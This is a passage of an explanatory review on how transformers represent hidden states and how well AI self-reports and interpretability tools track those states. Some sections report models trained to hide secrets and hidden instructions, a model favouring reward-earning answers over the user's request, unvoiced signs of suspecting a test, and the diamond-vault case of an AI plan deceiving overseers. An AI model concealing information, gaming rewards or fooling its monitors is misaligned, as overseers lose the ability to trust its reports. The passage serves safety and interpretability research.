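A linear representation isn't necessary for good prediction. Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. So the result for trained networks is about what training produces. Shai and colleagues also note that they didn't test whether the network uses the beliefs to make its predictions.

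### Several hidden processes at once

Real text depends on many hidden variables, and the number of joint states grows quickly as variables are added. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combines five hidden processes, each with three states, into a single stream of tokens. A joint belief about all five takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, while a separate belief about each takes two, or ten in total. If the processes are independent given the tokens, those ten numbers contain the same information as the joint belief.

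After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream, and the five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular directions. This also happened in networks with enough room for all 242 numbers.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so its beliefs about the five processes become linked, and storing them separately loses information. The networks still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, they later spread into more dimensions and predicted better. So early in training, a network can drop distinctions that matter for prediction, because the way it learns favours representing the processes separately.

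In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this to agents that respond to one another. A transformer trained on the actions of two such agents represented a separate belief about each. To test whether the network used these beliefs, the researchers replaced one with the belief a different history would have produced. The network's next prediction moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer would predict from the new belief. This kind of editing worked poorly for some other processes.

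They also hid one agent's actions from the record. An ideal observer then needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, because it could no longer keep separate beliefs about the two agents. Transformers trained on the shorter record used 27 dimensions on average instead of 16. Similarly, the wet-or-dry record of Oz's weather has more causal states than the full weather.

Separate beliefs in a transformer don't show that separate agents produced the data. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint record of two variables could have come from two agents in a feedback loop. Often the record can be divided between two agents in several ways, and Ehrlich and colleagues don't establish which one a transformer will favour.

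### Natural text and larger models

In these experiments the hidden process produced the entire "language". In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) instead hid one known variable in ordinary prose. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea nudged its internal activity in one of eight directions, ordered in a ring. After each token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 or changed to one of its two neighbours.

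Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone. An ideal observer who knows the writer's exact odds for every token could name the current direction correctly 76% of the time. A linear formula applied to the new network did so 58% of the time, and it accounted for 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs (R² = 0.49).

Most of this doesn't depend on the ring. A second network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, still reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. It could identify each direction from recent words but hadn't been trained on the ring's pattern of transitions. Only the remaining 0.08 can reflect learning how the direction moves.

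Clearer evidence came from the networks' average activity for each direction. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange the eight directions in a circle, the true order fitted the first network's averages best. In the second network, the true order did not fit unusually well.

Large language models can also learn a hidden process from the prompt, without further training. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight language models, the largest with about nine billion parameters. The researchers gave them sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these sources themselves, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the training data. Linear formulas recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

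These figures overstate the evidence, because researchers can fit a formula to thousands of numbers at each position in such a model. Balcells and colleagues also used letters from simpler sources, in which each letter was independent of the earlier ones or depended only on the previous one. They calculated the beliefs of someone who mistook these letters for the original source's output. For three of the four families of sources, the formulas recovered even these beliefs surprisingly well. In most cases the fit was still better for the original sources, and the margin was wider where the theory predicted it would be.

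The models' own forecasts were also less accurate than the predictions the formulas could extract. For most sources, the largest model predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last few letters.

Balcells and colleagues then overwrote the belief at the last ten positions. In the later layers, this shifted the prediction to the one the new belief implies, while inserting a random belief did not. But the next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so changing the belief usually changes them too, and the shift might come from those probabilities alone. They also changed the part of the belief that can vary without changing those probabilities, and could detect the change in later layers. Whether this change affects later predictions remains open.

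### Do equal states get equal continuations?

The theory of optimal prediction describes a perfect predictor. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't predict how a network will generalise to sequences that weren't in its training data. Researchers can test this from the network's behaviour, without looking inside it.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They ask whether a model gives the same continuations to two histories that lead to the same true state (*compression*), and different continuations to histories that lead to different states (*distinction*).

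A test that checks only the next token can miss a model's complete failure to represent the underlying state. Suppose players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks a column at random doesn't keep track of the discs, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

For their main test, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. The true state is the current intersection together with the destination. The networks learned from shortest routes, from shortest routes with distorted street lengths, or from random walks:

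| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection decoded | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Distorted shortest | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The compression score is 100% if the network always allows the same continuations after different routes to the same state. Some continuations are valid from one state but not from another. The distinction score is the share of these that the network also treats as valid from the first state but not the second.

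The low distinction scores for shortest routes partly result from the training data. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would reject legal detours, so it would also miss many of these continuations. But it would pass the compression test, because the shortest way onwards doesn't depend on how the driver reached the intersection.

These results also show that a state can be readable from a network without the network's behaviour depending on it in the right way. In the network trained on shortest routes, a linear formula recovered the current intersection 91% of the time, yet the network usually allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place.

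That network also produced far fewer valid routes after unexpected turns. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half the turns, although it had failed half the compression test. A low compression score is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't show how badly a model will do on a particular task.

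Language models had similar trouble with puzzles about three people in three seats. Two sets of clues that leave the same seating arrangements possible should allow the same further clues. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues left only one possible arrangement, but scored 21% on compression and 56% on distinction. The best compression score among eight models was 53%.

### What carries over to a new task

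A network might represent the right states but not rely on them when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by training networks further on small sets of examples whose answers depend only on the true state. A network that generalises by state should give the same answer to any two inputs with the same state.

The researchers first trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the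 force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

This test may be a little unfair, since a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit in the simulation, so a network could predict positions well without representing it. But Vafa and colleagues also tried pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion, and the formula was still wrong. An earlier network by Pablo Lemos and colleagues did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits, but they had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

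Tests on the board game Othello suggest that the networks rely on which moves are legal next rather than the full state of the board. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves, then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they usually allowed the same next moves as the true ones. In further tests, the networks were also more likely to give two different boards the same answer when the boards had the same legal moves. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.62 for telling boards apart, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.84.

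Grouping boards by their legal next moves is the same mistake as merging "0 then 1" with "1 then 0" in the three-symbol machine, because two boards with the same legal moves now can have different legal moves later. The mistake may do little harm in ordinary play, since a transformer can use the full list of past moves for each prediction. It does more harm in a new task that depends on the board itself, such as determining which side has more pieces.

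More recent evidence suggests that stronger models do better but haven't solved the problem. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gives models 1,500 tokens of a random walk through a hidden layout, then a task that depends on the layout. Open-weight models did poorly, even with worked examples in the prompt. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, frontier models from 2025 that write out their reasoning before answering, did better, especially when the layout was a simple line.

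### Many world models, one interface

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) shows that the right set of states depends on what the states are for, whereas testing whether a network has "the" right states assumes that there is only one such set. The paper considers simulated worlds for testing AI agents before release. An agent interacts with the world only through an *interface*, defined as the probability of each series of outcomes given each series of actions. Many different world models can produce the same interface, and no agent, however capable, could tell them apart.

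One of these models, the *ε-transducer*, extends the ε-machine to systems that respond to actions. It puts two histories of actions and outcomes in the same state if they give the same odds for future outcomes, whatever the agent does next. A model is *predictive* if its state contains no information about future outcomes beyond what the past provides. Rosas and colleagues prove that the ε-transducer is the smallest predictive model. Merging the states that behave alike in any other predictive model produces the ε-transducer.

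Models that aren't predictive can be smaller than predictive ones. The machine that displays 0s and 1s has two hidden states, although its record has infinitely many causal states. A model can sometimes be even smaller if it uses *quasi-probabilities*, which sum to one but can be negative.

Suppose a box has a left and a right button, and a screen shows which of them work: both, only the left, only the right, or neither. The agent presses one button and sees whether a lamp lights. The box then picks one of the four settings with equal odds and shows it on the screen.

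An ordinary model of the box needs four states, one for each setting. A model with quasi-probabilities needs only three, because it can describe "both" as "only the left" plus "only the right" minus "neither". This gives the correct chance that the lamp lights for each button: 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 for the left and 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 for the right. But a probability of −1 for "neither" has no ordinary meaning, and nobody can run the model by drawing a state at random.

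Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single world model is best for every purpose. Models that use quasi-probabilities need less memory but are hard to interpret, while the ε-transducer shows what an agent could learn from its interactions. Tracing a bad outcome back to its causes requires a model that can run in reverse, which only some models can do.

The choice of model also affects what researchers find when they look inside a network. Suppose a network stored only the three-state description of the box, and a researcher used a linear formula to estimate the probabilities of the four settings from the network's internal activity. The best formula would reach an R² of only 0.67, although the network could predict the lamp perfectly. A poor fit can therefore mean that the researcher was looking for the wrong set of states.

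## When do an AI's words match the states they are meant to report?

A language model's answer to a question involves three separate things: the word it outputs, the internal state that produced the word, and the process the word names. The process may be in the world, like the weather, or inside the model, like the steps that led to an answer. A word can describe the process correctly and still leave out the part of the internal state that affects what happens next.

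### A forecaster with two words

Suppose a program receives the wet-or-dry record of Oz and forecasts as well as that record allows by counting the dry days since the last rain. But when someone asks about today's weather, it can answer only "rain" or "dry". This case and the variations below apply the theory; they are not experimental findings.

| Dry days so far | Word | Program's chance of rain tomorrow | Listener's chance, from the word alone |
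|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | rain | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | dry | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| 2 | dry | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | dry | 32.1% | 33.3% |

The program's answer is always true and sincere, but "dry" leaves out the count on which its forecast depends. In Oz, the listener loses only about 0.002 bits a day on average as a result. The loss is much larger if the program reports on the lamp that repeats red, red, green, because someone who hears only "red" can't tell which colour comes next. In both cases, a listener who writes down every report can work out what the single word left out.

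An AI's words can also be more specific than the state they are meant to report. Suppose a simpler program bases its forecast on a state that distinguishes only rain, the first dry day and any later dry day. If it reports that the dry spell has lasted four days, the number can't have come from that state. The program must have reread the record or made the number up. Even a correct number would not show that the forecast uses it.

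An AI's words may also group situations differently from its states. Suppose people in Oz want to know whether the weather is "bad", meaning rain or snow. The program's states are counts of dry days, and any count above zero can occur on either a nice or a snowy day. From the second dry day on, snow is more likely than nice weather, so if the program has to answer yes or no, its best answer is "yes". That answer is wrong 20–29% of the time, even though the program has made no error. It could avoid the problem by giving the odds.

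### Swapping one state for another

Researchers can find out what a state represents by changing it. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied causal abstraction to neural networks in 2021 using *interchange interventions*. They ran a network on two inputs, copied an internal state from one run into the other, and checked whether the output changed as a higher-level description predicted.

Suppose we think one state in an Oz forecaster holds the length of the dry spell. If we copy that state from a run with two dry days into a run with one, the forecast of rain should fall from 37.5% to 30%. If the next day is also dry, the forecast should then be 32.1%, as after three dry days, rather than 30%, as after two. A state that held only tomorrow's odds would pass the first check but fail the second.

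*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and activated one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". "Texas" is therefore a good name for the internal state, because it predicts both the model's answer and the effect of changing the feature. But the features came from a substitute network that imitates the original, and each analysis takes a lot of human work.

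### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the general problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera there will show if the AI follows a given plan. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. A person who saw only the predicted video would approve such a plan, even if the AI's internal state represented the theft. The problem is how to train a *reporter* to read that state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

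People can provide training answers only for cases they understand. In those cases, a reporter that translates the AI's state will score no better than one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ when the video fools people, which is when an honest answer matters most.

The AI may also not divide the world as people do. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding what in the AI's world model, if anything, corresponds to a concept such as "diamond". Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which a translation must exist, but doesn't supply one. Rosas and colleagues showed that different world models can produce identical behaviour, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which model a reporter has to translate.

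In an early attempt in 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues searched for truth in a network's activations without using human answers. They looked for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one, as their probabilities of being true should. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues replied in 2023 that many features other than truth meet this condition, including the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt. More recently, researchers have mostly asked models directly or trained other models to read their activations.

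### Asking a model about a planted state

If researchers plant a state themselves, they know what a correct report would be. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with 50 words. For example, to get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations on some trials. To succeed, the model had to first say that it had noticed something, before any mention of the concept, and then name the concept correctly.

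Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injected patterns did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose usual answer was no, which suggests that its reports of detection did not come from a general bias toward yes. Random patterns had to be stronger to have any effect, and even then the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

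In most trials the model failed to report the injection, sometimes even when the injected concept affected its answer. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied having any injected thought but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

In another test, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called it an accident. If Lindsey also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before the word, it tended to say that the word was intentional. This is good evidence that the answer depends on an earlier internal state. The model's report now matched the planted state, but it was wrong about where the word came from, since Lindsey had written it in both cases.

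### Noticing and naming

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looks for the cause of such reports in Gemma3-27B, an open-weight model, using 500 concepts. Certain features, called gates, normally promote the answer "No", and an injection suppresses them. When the researchers restored the most important gates to their normal activity, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. So the model's claim to have noticed something depends on a state that the injection changes.

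Naming the concept depends much less on the gates. The researchers also made the model begin its answer as if it had detected a thought, so that it only had to name the thought. Resetting the gates then reduced its accuracy only from 57.7% to 46.2%. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) likewise found that large open models can detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". For these models, "something is unusual" may be the most specific report the state supports.

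When a concept is injected into a model, noticing the injection is stronger evidence of introspection than naming the concept. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett warn of *causal bypassing*, in which an intervention produces a correct report by a route that doesn't pass through the state in question. Injecting a pattern for bread makes the model more likely to say "bread" whether or not it introspects, so naming the concept proves little. But bread has no obvious connection with the idea of an injected thought, so bypassing is less likely to explain why the model reports one.

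A model can also hold information about an injection that its answers don't reveal. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers confined the injection to the first of two turns, so the model had to rely on stored activations. According to the summary in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the model's answers seldom mentioned the injection, although its middle layers showed signs of detection. Detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work.

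These experiments use artificial states, and Lindsey says it's unclear how the results apply to ordinary use. Some of the models' answers described emotional reactions to the injections, but the experiments can't show whether any internal state corresponds to those descriptions.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which a linear formula predicted from a model's hidden states whether its answer was correct. The model's stated confidence gave almost no information about this. The hidden states therefore contain useful information that is mostly missing from what the model writes. This is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that the model uses the information, or that changing it would change how confidently the model behaves.

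### Training a second model to read the first

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples with known answers, then tested them on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. When the secret was a hidden instruction, the oracle found it 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

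An activation may represent a concept even if an oracle doesn't find it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can turn into the intended answer, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. The question can also lead an oracle to invent something. In tests by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), rewording a question changed their oracles' accuracy by up to ten percentage points.

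*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by the same researchers, describes an alternative that needs no questions. One copy of a model turns an activation h into a description z, and a second copy turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance between h and ĥ, which doesn't require anyone to know what h represents. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

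This objective doesn't require the description to be true or readable. The researchers kept the descriptions readable by first training both copies on summaries and then penalising drift from that style. The descriptions still often contained false statements about the text the model was reading, and their rate hardly changed during training. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones.

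### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that reconstruction rewards a description for identifying the right activation, not for correctly explaining what the activation does. Suppose a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a description lists those words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the list alone is enough to reconstruct the state, the claim about softening adds nothing to the score, and a false claim with a similar effect on the reconstruction would score just as well.

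Bazzani and Mossing (2026) provide some evidence for this worry in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for 500 rounds. All their measures of usefulness improved during the first 100. After that, the reconstructions kept getting better, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's historical period or a plausible method for solving a maths problem.

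The descriptions can still reveal information that a model doesn't report well. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B about a writer's age, a writer's native language and a book's period. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its activations than when it read the original text. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the same facts would not count as hidden knowledge for that model.

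Researchers can test whether a description names a state that affects behaviour by editing the description and checking whether the behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words to mouse words, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's state. The edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

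That edit contained the word "mouse", so it might have made that word more likely without changing any plan. Another test avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice, but point out that it might be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The edit would shift the model's answers in the same direction in all three cases.

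The same ambiguity affects reports that a model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of suspicion in descriptions of 50 tokens from each conversation. The signs appeared in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. They became more common when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards "this is a test", and usually less common when the prompts were more realistic. So the descriptions follow something that differs between tests and ordinary use. But Šekrst and Geld note that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way, so "the model believes this is a test" may be a human category that does not match the model's own categories.

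### Do the descriptions predict behaviour?

A description that explains what a model did should help someone predict what the model would do in a slightly different situation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code whose parameters were called "max" and "min". It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

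Researchers gave AI agents a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would affect the model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of labelled features. None of the three tools improved the predictions for either of the models studied, with any of the three families of AI agent.

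The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When the change affected the behaviour, they stated the cause only 0.6% of the time. The tools changed the agents' predictions and sometimes improved them, but misleading output cancelled the gains. The agents could not experiment on the model, so the result does not apply to methods that change internal states.

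Closely reproducing a model's internal state may not be enough to reproduce its behaviour. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a module that edits a model's activations as if the prompt had suggested that the author of a moral dilemma was in the wrong. Training the module to match the resulting activations transferred the behaviour less well than training it to match the resulting outputs. The small part of an activation that a reconstruction misses may therefore be the part that drives the behaviour, much as rare events account for half of the entropy production in the F1-ATPase model.

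### Do human words fit a network?

One reason to doubt a model's account of its own thinking is that models learn to talk about thinking from people, whose thinking may work differently. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The model had learned to add and to explain addition from different kinds of evidence, and nothing in its training required its explanation to match the method it used.

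People's accounts of themselves have similar faults. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers then secretly swapped the photographs, and many people gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. A coherent explanation from a person or a model is therefore only weak evidence that the explanation is accurate.

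We also have reasons to expect some human words to fit a network's internal states. Networks learn to predict human writing, and what people write next often depends on things that already have names, such as the state Dallas is in. A network that represents those things will predict better. Wentworth and Lorell add that researchers can often combine parts of separately trained networks, which suggests that different networks learn similar representations.

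Training can also create states that make self-reports more accurate. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma3-27B reported detecting an injected thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. In another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, accurate detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and training only to imitate good answers did not produce it. In Gemma, adding a learned vector to every computation raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts outside its training set, without false positives. The researchers think this vector mainly makes the model more likely to report what it already detects.

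Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter their own behaviour, using the measured results as the correct answers. The models' predictions improved on new cases, including a type of test they had not seen in training. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker, mixed results. So training on measured results can make a model's answers about its own behaviour more accurate, at least for yes-or-no questions. But the models may have learned general rules about how they behave without inspecting their internal states.

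### Can any concept be made to fit?

A close match between words and states means little if the mapping between them is flexible enough. Suppose the Oz forecaster's activations differ at least slightly on each of 1,000 days. A lookup table can then match every day's activations to the phase of the moon without error. The table would fail on new days, but a more complex mapping could work on them too. If the activations retain the last 20 reports, a decoder can compute whether the number of wet days among them was odd or even. It will be right on new days, even though the forecaster neither calculates nor needs this.

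Interventions help, but a sufficiently flexible mapping can also fit their results. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can count as implementing any algorithm if there is no limit on the mapping's complexity. They also found mappings that passed every interchange test on a language task, even though the networks had random weights and couldn't do the task.

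Researchers can guard against this by choosing a simple type of mapping in advance and trying the same method on an untrained network. Dennett's test for real patterns also favors simple mappings, because a mapping as long as the data it describes captures no pattern. It also helps if the mapping was built for another purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs only to reconstruct activations, so they could not have fitted it to the experiment with odd and even numbers. They still had to choose where to apply the edit and how strongly, but the change from "reward" to "penalty" had already determined which numbers should become more common.
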